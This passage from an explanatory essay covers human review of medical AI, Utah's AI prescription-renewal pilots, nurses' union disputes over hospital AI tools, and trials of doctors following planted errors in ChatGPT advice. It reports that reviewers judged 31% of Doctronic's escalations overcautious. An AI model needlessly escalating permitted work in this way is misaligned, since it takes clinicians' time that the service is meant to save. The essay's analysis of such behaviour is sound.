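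The essay also compares medicine to chess. A computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and by 2017 AI alone had surpassed even the best teams of humans and computers. But a chess program has complete information about the board, whereas a patient's record may not mention that the daughter who sorted her pills has moved away. Chess shows that a human partner can stop being useful, but not when that will happen in tasks where the human has information the machine lacks.

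### The arithmetic of review

A reviewer affects the error rate in two ways. She corrects some of the AI's errors, and she overrules some outputs that were right. Suppose the AI errs in a share *e* of cases, the reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors, and she wrongly overrules a share *o* of the correct outputs. The share of cases that still end in error is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

The first term is the errors she misses, and the second is the errors she introduces. In the hypothetical numbers below, she corrects half of the AI's errors (*c* = 50%) and wrongly overrules 3% of its correct outputs (*o* = 3%).

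| AI's error rate | AI errors per 1,000 cases | Errors she corrects | Errors she introduces | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 27 | 77 (7.7%) |
| 5.7% | 57 | 28 | 28 | 57 (5.7%) |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 29 | 39 (3.9%) |

The reviewer behaves the same way in every row. With the weaker AI she prevents more errors than she causes, but with the best one she nearly doubles the error rate, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to wrongly change. Review has no net effect on the error rate when *e* = *o*/(*c* + *o*), which is about 5.7% here.

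This makes the essay's claim plausible for a very accurate AI. But the argument has a gap, because the break-even point depends on how the reviewer handles the AI's output, not on how well she would do alone. Suppose a doctor working alone would err in 15% of cases and an AI errs in 10%. The AI is more accurate, but her review still lowers its error rate to 7.7%. So AI could outperform physicians at a task well before their review starts to do harm.

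The formula also counts every error equally, although some medical errors do much more harm than others. Suppose a missed brain bleed does ten units of harm and an unnecessary second scan does one. Suppose also that the reviewer catches half the bleeds the AI misses, and that her own mistakes lead only to unnecessary scans. With the AI that errs in 2% of cases, the harm per 1,000 cases would be 200 units without review, from 20 missed bleeds. With review it would be about 129 units, from 10 missed bleeds and 29 unnecessary scans. Review would then reduce the harm to patients even though it nearly doubled the number of errors.

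A hospital could also send the reviewer only the cases where the AI is least certain. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases go to her and contain 12 of the AI's 20 errors. She would correct 6 of the 12 and introduce about 3 new ones. That would leave about 17 errors in total, compared with 20 without review and 39 with full review. This works only if the software can identify its doubtful cases, and Gitau warned that overconfident models often cannot.

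### Better answers and better care

Critics also object that a higher score on cases may not lead to healthier patients. The physician Sumant Ranji makes this argument in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, drawing on decades of work to improve hospital care. Hospitals learned to measure processes, such as whether doctors followed a guideline, because they are easy to count. Some of these measures had little connection with how patients fared, and they often failed to capture trust, communication and unintended harm. Ranji worries that researchers are repeating the mistake with AI by scoring how it takes histories, chooses tests and makes diagnoses, often with simulated patients.

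Ranji's example is a randomised trial of an LLM in Kenyan primary care clinics. The tool improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans, but it did not reduce treatment failure, the trial's main measure of patients' health. The tool only advised clinicians, so the trial can't show what AI would have achieved alone. Emanuel could even cite it as another disappointing result from clinicians working with AI. But it still supports Ranji's narrower point that better documentation doesn't necessarily mean better health for patients.

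Some critics add that patients need human contact. Prasad, an oncologist who finds the essay's forecast plausible, replies that comforting patients does not have to be a specialist's job. He guesses that oncologists spend perhaps 5% of their week on long end-of-life conversations, and suggests that a nurse or another doctor could have many of them. His reply is fair about comfort but weaker about decisions, because a patient may say something in such a conversation that changes which treatment makes sense.

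Ranji wants trials in real clinics that compare AI alone with clinicians and measure patients' health, experience and safety. Emanuel and his co-authors say that current rules on liability, regulation and payment limit such trials. For instance, epocrates notes that US reimbursement has no category for care delivered without a clinician. The rules therefore make it difficult to collect the evidence that might justify changing them. There are exceptions, and one is several years old.

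### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This condition, called diabetic retinopathy, can eventually cause blindness. People with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but many miss them. In a trial published in 2018, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested software called IDx-DR in primary care clinics. Clinic staff photographed patients' retinas, and the software decided whether each patient needed to see an eye specialist. No specialist checked the photographs before the patient got the result.

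The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes. Sánchez reports that the software detected 87.2% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, which met the targets agreed with the FDA. If 200 of every 1,000 people screened had the disease, the software would miss about 26 of them and unnecessarily refer about 74 others.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device it allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Other companies' systems followed, and US clinics gained a billing code for this type of screening in 2021. In the ACCESS trial, which Risa Wolf and colleagues published in 2024, researchers randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to AI screening during a clinic visit or to the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed the eye examination, compared with 22% of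 the others. The benefit came from doing the test during the visit. A specialist's examination may well be more accurate, but most of those referred for one did not have it.

Even so, adoption was slow. Kevin Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 US insurance claims for AI retinopathy screening up to mid-2023, although more than 30 million Americans have diabetes.

Autonomy is also much easier to justify in eye screening than in the work described in the JAMA essay. The software is used to answer one question about one kind of photograph. A specialist examines everyone it refers, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment. If it misses a patient's disease, the next screening should provide another chance to catch it. There are fewer such protections in managing a patient's blood pressure or depression over several years.

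### How Utah's prescription pilot works

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily relax state rules for a company that wants to test AI if the field's regulator agrees. It agreed to do this for Doctronic, a company whose chatbot answers health questions. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to Medical Economics (2026).

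The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out each step. For example, a woman who has run out of refills for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle. The software reads the label, matches her name and checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription. It then asks whether the drug is working, whether she has side effects or allergies, what else she takes, whether her health has changed, and whether she has had the relevant blood tests.

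If her answers fit the guidelines, the AI can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, or if the information conflicts, it passes her to a physician. She or her pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any point. The AI cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list had 192 drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners.

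The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

- **Phase one:** a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The original agreement set this phase at 250 patients.
- **Phase two:** the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and physicians review every one afterwards. This covers the next 1,000 patients.
- **Phase three:** physicians review a sample of 5–10% of renewals each month.

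Phase one therefore has a human in the loop, while the later phases have a human on the loop. The state has since tightened the rule for leaving phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a group of medicines now advances only after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval. Even in the later phases, each prescription will carry the name of a licensed physician, who may never have seen the case.

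Doctronic had little directly relevant evidence when the pilot began. Its proposal cited a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Diagnosing urgent-care patients and planning their treatment is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

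### What the first five months showed

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes the results the state published from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

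Out of 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72, and the first reviewer agreed with about 66 of those and questioned 6 or 7. The AI escalated the other 28, about 9 of them unnecessarily. The state welcomed this caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. But many of the unnecessary escalations would take up doctors' time, which the pilot aims to save.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a higher figure of 97%, the share of cases in which at least one of two physicians considered the renewal appropriate. The second physician examined cases in which the first had wanted more information, but not those the first had approved, so the second review could only raise the figure. The 91% figure better measures how often a single reviewer would have let the AI's decision through. In slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare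 AI*, officials said that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If so, many of the disagreements with the AI may reflect ordinary differences between doctors.

The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewer might not know that anything was missing. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a critical commentary in JAMA Health Forum, noted that the original plans did not include an independent evaluation. The state has since begun one.

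An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covered roughly the first three months. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where its AI and the clinicians disagreed, Doctronic had rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought they posed little danger to ordinary users. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for the later phases.

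### The medical board's request to suspend it

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, described the state's attitude as "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it". None of the five AI specialists who oversee the program is a doctor.

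The board's main argument was that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on "outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years", as quoted in KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* Doctors also use an expiring prescription to bring patients in, check on other problems and offer preventive care, according to the JAMA Health Forum commentary. A woman who renews her lisinopril from home may miss that visit, although the agreement limits how many renewals she can have before she sees a clinician.

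The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and invited it to examine the data. This was a reasonable answer about phase one, but the board was also worried about what would happen when that review ended. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

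Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined in detail one of the critics' concerns, whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it may not show falling kidney function, a recent pregnancy, or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug.

The office pointed out that existing practice is often no better. Covering doctors approve refills from a queue with little individual review, telehealth companies prescribe to patients whose records they have never seen, and Utah pharmacists can dispense emergency refills without asking the prescriber. This is the right comparison, since the AI is replacing that routine and not a careful annual check-up. But the office conceded that missing records matter most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

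It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and note their reasons if they decline. It decided against making records compulsory because about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and a strict rule might exclude the people who most need the service.

The office reasoned in part that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. However, the same memorandum proposes requiring blood tests for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and on three drugs that prevent clots, all on the list. It also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms. The state later removed flecainide and butalbital, an ingredient in some headache pills. These changes suggest that the board and other critics found real gaps, and that the state was willing to fix some of them while the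 pilot continued.

### How much a clean safety record proves

The original plan for phase one called for 250 patients, which is too few to show that serious incidents almost never happen, even if none of those patients suffers one.

If the true rate of serious incidents is *p* per patient, the chance of seeing none among 250 patients is (1 − *p*)^250. At a rate of 1.2%, that chance is about 5%, so a system that seriously harmed 12 patients in every 1,000 would still show no serious incidents in about one in 20 pilots of this size. By the usual statistical convention, 250 patients without an incident can therefore rule out rates above roughly 1.2%, but not lower rates. Dividing three by the number of patients gives approximately this limit.

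Another 1,000 patients without an incident would lower the upper limit on the incident rate to about 0.24%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients without an incident. A first phase with no incidents could not exclude a rate of 1.2%, which would be unacceptable for routine refills, though nothing suggests that Doctronic's rate is anywhere near that high.

Even with more patients, a clean record in phase one would not show that the AI is safe alone, because a physician could stop any dangerous renewal. It would show only that the AI and the physician were safe together. Assessing the AI's own safety requires letting it act alone or studying what would have happened if the physicians had not intervened. Their disagreements with the AI are therefore more informative than the absence of incidents. Both measures could miss slow harms, since a patient on an unsuitable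 dose may not become ill until long after the renewal.

### From refills to new prescriptions

Fierce Healthcare reported that the Doctronic pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began. The best-known American test of AI prescribing had so far required a doctor to approve every renewal. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision by the state.

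Utah had meanwhile approved more pilots. One, with Legion Health, covers prescription refills, and its AI must hand over patients who show signs of suicidality or mania. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI to reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first 250. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of this standard, although the two pilots may count disagreements differently.

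Utah added three more pilots in October 2026, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). August AI will handle refills, and Expect Fitness will use AI to prepare care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Nolla Health will go further than the refill pilots by having its AI diagnose acne and write patients' first prescriptions for it. The starting price is $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

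The state has kept Nolla's task narrow. The AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. At first, two physicians will independently review every prescription, compared with one in the Doctronic pilot. Nolla can move to weekly reviews after the fact only if the AI and the physicians agree at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and the AI never misses a condition that should have made it stop. In the long run, physicians will check at least 10% of cases each month.

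If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must report it to the state within 24 hours and return to full human review. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large hospital groups, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on. In slides for the medical board, the state asked for help evaluating about 40 further proposals.

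## The case that AI takes jobs and control from health workers

Utah's officials and its medical board argued about whether software can renew a prescription safely. Nurses' unions and the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the technology industry, think safety is only part of the problem. They say AI moves decisions from bedside staff to software and distant managers, and leaves staff correcting output they never asked for. They also accuse hospitals of using talk of a nursing shortage to justify employing fewer people.

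Aretha Morgan, a children's emergency nurse and union board member in New York, said employers were "using these technologies to erode our ability to practice our clinical judgment" (Advisory Board, 2024). An intensive care nurse in San Diego told the journalist Isobel Cockerell that AI could destroy nurses' intuition and skills.

Most American unions are less hostile to AI than National Nurses United (NNU). Mills Rodrigo reports that many ask for a say in how employers introduce AI but do not reject it. Cathy Kennedy, one of NNU's presidents, traces the union's harder line to its long fight against earlier algorithms that hospitals presented as an answer to nursing shortages.

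### Whether there is a shortage

Wells and Park call the nursing shortage a myth in AI Now's November 2026 report on nursing. They point out that health care leads US job growth and that nearly 15% of American jobs are in health and social assistance. In their view, wards are short of nurses because hospitals cut costs.

Hospital administrators cite an estimate that more than 100,000 nurses left the workforce during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the US government expects over 190,000 openings for nurses every year through 2032, according to Euronews (2025). HCA Healthcare, the largest US hospital chain, describes staff shortages in the American Medical Association's *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care* and says "the answer is not simply adding staff".

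Neither set of figures settles the question. The 190,000 openings include posts left by retiring nurses, so that figure is not a count of missing nurses. Strong job growth across health care also doesn't mean that a particular hospital can fill its night shifts. The answer depends partly on how many licensed nurses would return to bedside care for better pay or fewer patients. If few would, AI fills a gap that hospitals cannot fill otherwise, but if many would, AI makes it easier for hospitals not to hire them.

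### How AI Now studied nurses' work

Wells and Park built an inventory of the AI tools a nurse encounters in a typical day. They started with tools that nurses named in focus groups, added others from industry and news sources, and revised the list after a workshop. They left out older scoring charts, such as the Braden scale for estimating the risk of pressure sores, because experts set the rules by hand. They examined three products in depth: Timpani for scheduling, Oxevision for monitoring patients and Epic for charting.

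According to a Chinese news brief on the study, 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙* (2026), Wells and Park held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses from six states, and about 60 nurses attended the workshop. All of them belonged to NNU. The study found that hospitals were introducing AI quickly, often without telling nurses what had changed. Independent evidence that the tools worked as advertised was limited, and it was unclear who was responsible when one made a mistake.

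Focus groups can reveal problems that managers may not see. For example, a nurse who explains that nobody on her ward can change the schedule shows researchers how workers can lose control in practice. But focus groups with 16 members of a union that campaigns against hospital AI cannot show how common the problem is, as Wells and Park acknowledge. They also say they cannot compare different kinds of hospital. Focus groups also cannot establish that patients fared worse than they would have without the software. The fictional night shift that opens the report needs similar caution, because a composite can combine the bad moments of many shifts.

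### Who controls the schedule

HCA developed the scheduling software Timpani with the data company Palantir. The aim was to ease workforce shortages and improve retention, according to *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules* in Becker's Hospital Review. Timpani forecasts how many patients a unit will have and drafts a schedule based on nurses' skills and preferences. About 130 of HCA's 190 locations use it.

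Nurses in AI Now's focus groups said that Timpani had scheduled six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) summarises similar complaints that Wired had published in October. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida and an NNU leader, said she had requested 50 particular shifts over four months and got different ones more than half the time. On some recent shifts all four of her colleagues were junior, so she delayed care for the sickest patients while she helped with milder cases. *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) also reports complaints about ignored preferences and staffing at several locations.

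HCA says that nursing leaders, not Timpani, make the final decisions. Nurses told Wired that some local managers could edit the schedules at first, but now have to send problems to a central team in Nashville, which decides appeals without speaking to the nurse. If that is right, people still have control, but they are hundreds of miles from the ward and may not know, for example, that three of the four nurses on a shift qualified only last year.

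HCA also says that Timpani schedules nurses on only 1% of the days they ask to have off. Even at that rate, a nurse who asked for 50 days off a year would have about a 40% chance of having to work on at least one of them, assuming each request fails independently. Lee Barker, an NNU leader at an HCA psychiatric centre in Missouri, said that essentially every nurse there had been scheduled on a requested day off in less than a year. For both statements to be true, requests would probably have to fail more often at that centre than average, or its nurses would have to make many more of them.

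The company says it cannot judge software by the opinions of 16 union members, and it points to the benefits for managers. *HCA Healthcare's strategic approach to scaling artificial intelligence* reports that scheduling now takes two to three hours per cycle. Michael Schlosser, an HCA executive, has written that Timpani reduced the use of expensive contract nurses and improved retention. Nurses say they now spend more time swapping shifts and appealing, so some of the work may have moved from managers to them. Barker says several colleagues quit because of the software, which is hard to reconcile with better retention, although one centre could differ from the chain as a whole.

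Outsiders would need HCA's scheduling data to tell who is right. Angelique Russell, a former data science manager, alleges in a lawsuit filed in July 2026 that HCA routinely deleted data needed for an audit and fired her for raising concerns. HCA had not responded in court when Wired published its report.

### Monitoring and charting

Oxevision, the monitoring product in the AI Now study, uses a camera and an infrared sensor to measure a patient's pulse and breathing without contact, and it can alert staff to worrying movements. Such monitoring affects a nurse's control over her time. In the composite story, a nurse is with one patient when a virtual nurse, whose name and location she never learns, sends her to another patient at risk of falling. The alert could prevent a broken hip, but the remote nurse may be setting her priorities without knowing what is happening in the first room.

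The unions object both to the time nurses spend typing notes and to how hospitals use those notes. Epic's electronic health record can estimate patients' acuity, meaning how much nursing care they need. National Nurses United describes a version that analyses nurses' entries every four to five hours and predicts the staffing for the next shift. A nurse with a deteriorating patient will often treat the patient first and write the notes later. If the prediction runs before the notes are in, the software may underestimate the work and recommend too few nurses for the next shift, who will then fall behind on their own notes.

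The union says the software never properly counts some other work. Continuous bladder irrigation requires a nurse to return to the room repeatedly, but nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large health system based in California, say the software gives it too little weight. One of them, Deb Quinto Capistrano, teaches patients about their condition throughout their stay but says she gets credit for it only when a patient is being discharged. Hospitals could fix these omissions by changing the formula. Until they do, managers who follow the score will underestimate how much time this care takes.

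Nurses also have to deal with false alarms. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, many hospitals adopted Epic's algorithm for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and later evaluations found it much less accurate than the company had advertised. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan found that it missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis but raised alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. Epic says that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with the model, and that a second version performs better.

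The unions' complaint is in tension with the doctors' demand for a human in the loop. Peter Lazes and Paul Clark, who study labour relations in health care at Penn State University, told Jacobin (*Bronx Hospital Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Their Jobs*, 2026) that nurses are liable for mistakes in AI-written notes and have to fix them. Requiring a nurse to check every output gives her another task, and unless the hospital allows time for it, she will do it badly or take the time from patients.

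### What the union's survey found

National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 registered nurses in early 2024 and called for an immediate pause in introducing AI in health care. Among nurses whose hospitals used automated predictions of patients' outcomes, risks or discharge needs, 40% said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgment. Overall, 60% did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI.

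The survey also asked about handoffs, when an outgoing nurse briefs the incoming one. Jacobin reports that 12% of respondents said AI was now part of handoffs, and 48% of those said its assessments did not match the nurses' own. That comes to roughly 280 nurses who said AI was part of handoffs, about 130 of whom reported mismatches.

All these figures come from people the union reached, and nurses who were unhappy with AI had more reason to answer. A mismatch also doesn't show who was right, because nobody compared the two assessments with what later happened to the patient. The 40% figure is more useful because a nurse can reliably report whether a screen lets her change a number. But a locked score matters much less if she can ignore it than if it determines how many nurses work the next shift.

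### Twelve nursing posts at Montefiore

Twelve nurses did utilization review for Montefiore Medical Center's three Bronx campuses. They read patients' charts and argued to insurers that the care was medically necessary, so that the insurers would pay. One of them, Marilyn Shuler, had worked at the hospital for 39 years. She told The Guardian that the job often involved complex discussions about medication changes and discharge plans, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026).

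When the nurses returned in February 2026 from a 41-day strike, they had to start using a Datavant tool that shortens the process of sending patients' information to insurers. The Real News Network reports that they assumed it would help clear the backlog from the strike, but managers told them to keep using it when the number of cases returned to normal. On 28 May, the hospital wrote that it would eliminate their jobs in 45 days.

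What replaced the nurses is still unclear. Datavant calls itself an AI platform on its website. Montefiore calls the tool a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork, and a spokesperson did not say whether it uses AI. Ajita Mathew, another of the nurses, told the Bronx Times that management had said Datavant was not AI. Managers had also said someone would click on the relevant parts of the chart to send them to the insurer, but Mathew did not know whether a nurse or a machine would do this.

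These accounts may describe the same product. Software that finds and forwards documents could replace much of the nurses' clerical work without making any clinical judgment. Shuler objects that most of her cases were complex and did not fit a template. If so, it matters who now argues the difficult cases with the insurer. Datavant holds the contract, but Jacobin reports that the nurses suspect managers are doing some of the work the company was supposed to cover.

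The 12 nursing posts in the Bronx are gone, but not all of the nurses have lost their jobs. Under their contract, they can use their seniority to claim other positions in the hospital, and some are retiring instead. Whether this counts as displacement by AI depends on how much of the work Datavant automated. If the company mostly moved the work to people elsewhere, the posts were lost to outsourcing.

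The union NYSNA warned in *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026) that without the nurses' judgment a patient's surgery might never get approved. This could happen when the insurer has to approve care in advance. When the patient has already had the treatment, a badly argued case is more likely to cost the hospital its payment, which gives Montefiore a reason to keep arguing cases well. Nobody has published evidence that the new arrangement has harmed patients or that it works well. A fair test would compare denials, successful appeals and delays before and after July, and look at complex cases separately.

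### The telemetry technicians in Springfield

Wilkins reports that dozens of telemetry technicians, who watch patients' heart rhythms, will lose their jobs at Mercy Health's hospital in Springfield, Ohio. The hospital calls the change an upgrade that brings critical information closer to the bedside, but it does not mention AI or explain how the new system reads a heart tracing.

The new system could range from monitors that forward alarms to a nurse's phone to an algorithm that interprets every heartbeat. The evidence for such algorithms is better than the unions tend to acknowledge. In the study of home heart recordings by Johnson and colleagues, software missed far fewer critical rhythm disturbances than technicians did, although it raised more false alarms. But nobody in that setting had to reach the patient within minutes, and the result is weak evidence about a product that only forwards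 alarms.

In either case, the task passes to the bedside nurses. A technician at a central station can recognise a loose electrode and spare the nurse a trip. Suppose a nurse has five monitored patients and each sets off ten alarms in a shift, for a total of 50. At the rates in Shah and Senapati's review, 5 to 10 of those would need action. She could be better off than before if the new system filters out most of the others, but if it sends her all 50, she has taken on the technician's job as well as her own. One local resident wrote on Facebook that nurses at the hospital expected more work.

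An earlier dispute shows that unions also object when people do the monitoring from far away. In 2024, nurses and technicians at a hospital in Oxnard, California, picketed over a plan to move the technicians' work to a call centre in Phoenix. A nurse quoted in SEIU 121RN's *In the News* (2024) said there had already been delays of two minutes and miscommunication lasting up to 40 minutes. Mercy Health could fairly say that its plan avoids this problem by sending the data straight to the bedside. But a nurse who is busy with one patient cannot watch the screen for another, while technicians can keep watching because they don't have to wash or medicate patients.

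Nobody yet knows whether patients in Springfield will be safer. The hospital could find out by measuring how long staff take to respond to dangerous heart rhythms and how many they miss, if it also recorded both while the technicians were there. The technicians' union, SEIU District 1199, was meeting managers in late November to "determine next steps" for the technicians.

### What the unions want, and what they can enforce

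Shuler wanted Montefiore hospital to call off the layoffs and talk to the nurses who did the work. AI could assist them, but a licensed nurse would still do the final review. Lazes and Clark similarly want unions involved from the first discussion of a tool through its introduction.

Some of this is already in contracts. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA* reports that in 2024, nurses at 17 HCA hospitals in six states ratified agreements that NNU said would give them a say in how the company introduces AI. Under the contract that Montefiore's nurses won in their strike, if AI "causes a diminishment" in staffing or interferes with patient care, the hospital is supposed to meet the union to avoid those effects. The hospital also may not require AI that conflicts with or overrides nurses' reasonable clinical decisions.

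The first clause requires only a meeting, which is much weaker than a ban on cutting posts. Montefiore also says it does not know exactly what technology Datavant uses, so the clause may not apply. If an arbitrator accepts that argument, a hospital could avoid its promises about AI by hiring a contractor and not asking how the contractor does the work. The second clause protects nurses' decisions from being overridden, but it no longer helps once the hospital has removed the nurses who make them.

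The union has filed two grievances, which are formal complaints that an employer has broken the contract. One is about the failure to meet over the change, and the other is about the suspicion that managers are doing union members' work. Neither grievance had restored the posts by early December. In Missouri, the union at Barker's centre has filed a grievance over how HCA treats scheduling preferences, and it will probably go to arbitration.

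Staffing ratios, which limit how many patients each nurse has, are easier to enforce because anyone can count the people on a ward. California has set legal minimums since 2004. In New York, an arbitrator ordered Mount Sinai Hospital in 2023 to pay its neonatal intensive care nurses more than $127,000 for understaffed shifts. Ratios also limit how many bedside nurses a hospital can cut when AI saves time. But they would not have protected the jobs of the utilization review nurses or the telemetry technicians, because they count only nurses who care for patients.

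A law like California's No Robo Bosses Act might not help the Montefiore nurses either. According to Bot Mutiny, the act bars employers from dismissing or disciplining someone on the basis of AI output alone. A person has to review the case, and the employer must notify the worker in writing. But the act covers software that decides whom to fire, and at Montefiore, managers made the decision themselves and sent the nurses a letter 45 days ahead.

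To show that a member lost a job because of AI, a union needs to know what the software does and which tasks it has taken over, and the employer and its supplier hold that information. NNU says HCA has rejected its requests for information about Timpani. A contract that required hospitals to disclose this information before buying a tool would make the other protections easier to enforce, and it would prevent an employer from using its ignorance of a contractor's technology as an excuse.

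## Whether clinicians catch AI errors and keep the skill to do so

Researchers have planted errors in AI advice to test whether doctors notice them. In other experiments, the advice was mostly right, and researchers tested whether doctors used it well. A few studies have followed doctors who got used to AI and then had to work without it.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, published as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual resources. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half,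 the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registration, Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but detectable by a trained doctor.

Physicians who received the unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The average difference understates the effect of a single error, because the flawed group received advice without errors in half of its cases. If the whole loss came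 from the other three cases, it averaged about 28 points per case.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would have lowered the scores. A misprinted textbook or a mistaken colleague might have had the same effect, in which case the trial doesn't show that doctors trust AI too much. Sánchez cites an experiment that gives this objection some support. Physicians received the same wrong advice, which they believed came from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so some of the 14-point gap may come from correct advice helping one group rather than errors harming the other.

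The objection is a good one about the cause, but it makes little difference to the patient. A doctor who is supposed to correct the software has to reject its wrong advice, even if she would have believed the same advice from a colleague. Software can also advise her on every case, while a colleague does so only occasionally. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include the missing comparison with performance without AI. Correct advice greatly improved their chance of a correct decision, and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were alone.

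The same article reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than others do. It also reports that showing the reasons for a recommendation does not consistently help, and sometimes makes people trust a wrong recommendation more. This casts doubt on the FDA's decision to exempt some software from device regulation partly because a clinician can examine the reasons for its recommendations.

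Training did not protect the Pakistani physicians from the errors. It may have reduced the damage, but Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. Qazi's team has since tested a different remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained planted errors in three of them. All had access to the same advice, but half also saw two cues. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests. The other rated the accuracy of the advice on each case and displayed a red, amber or green light, based on the average judgment of three LLMs from different families.

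The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the errors lowered scores as much as in the first trial, the cues prevented about half of the drop. That is a useful gain, and a hospital could add the cues to its existing software.

But the other LLMs detected the errors, and the physicians only had to take notice. The method depends on the other models not making the same mistake. The researchers had written these errors themselves, so an unaltered LLM had a fair chance of spotting them. It would be less likely to spot an error that LLMs share, for example because the chart omits a drug the patient takes. The wrong advice might then get a green light, and the doctor could be more willing to accept it than if she had seen no light. The trial also tested both cues together, so it is unclear which one worked.

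### Wrong marks and missing marks on scans

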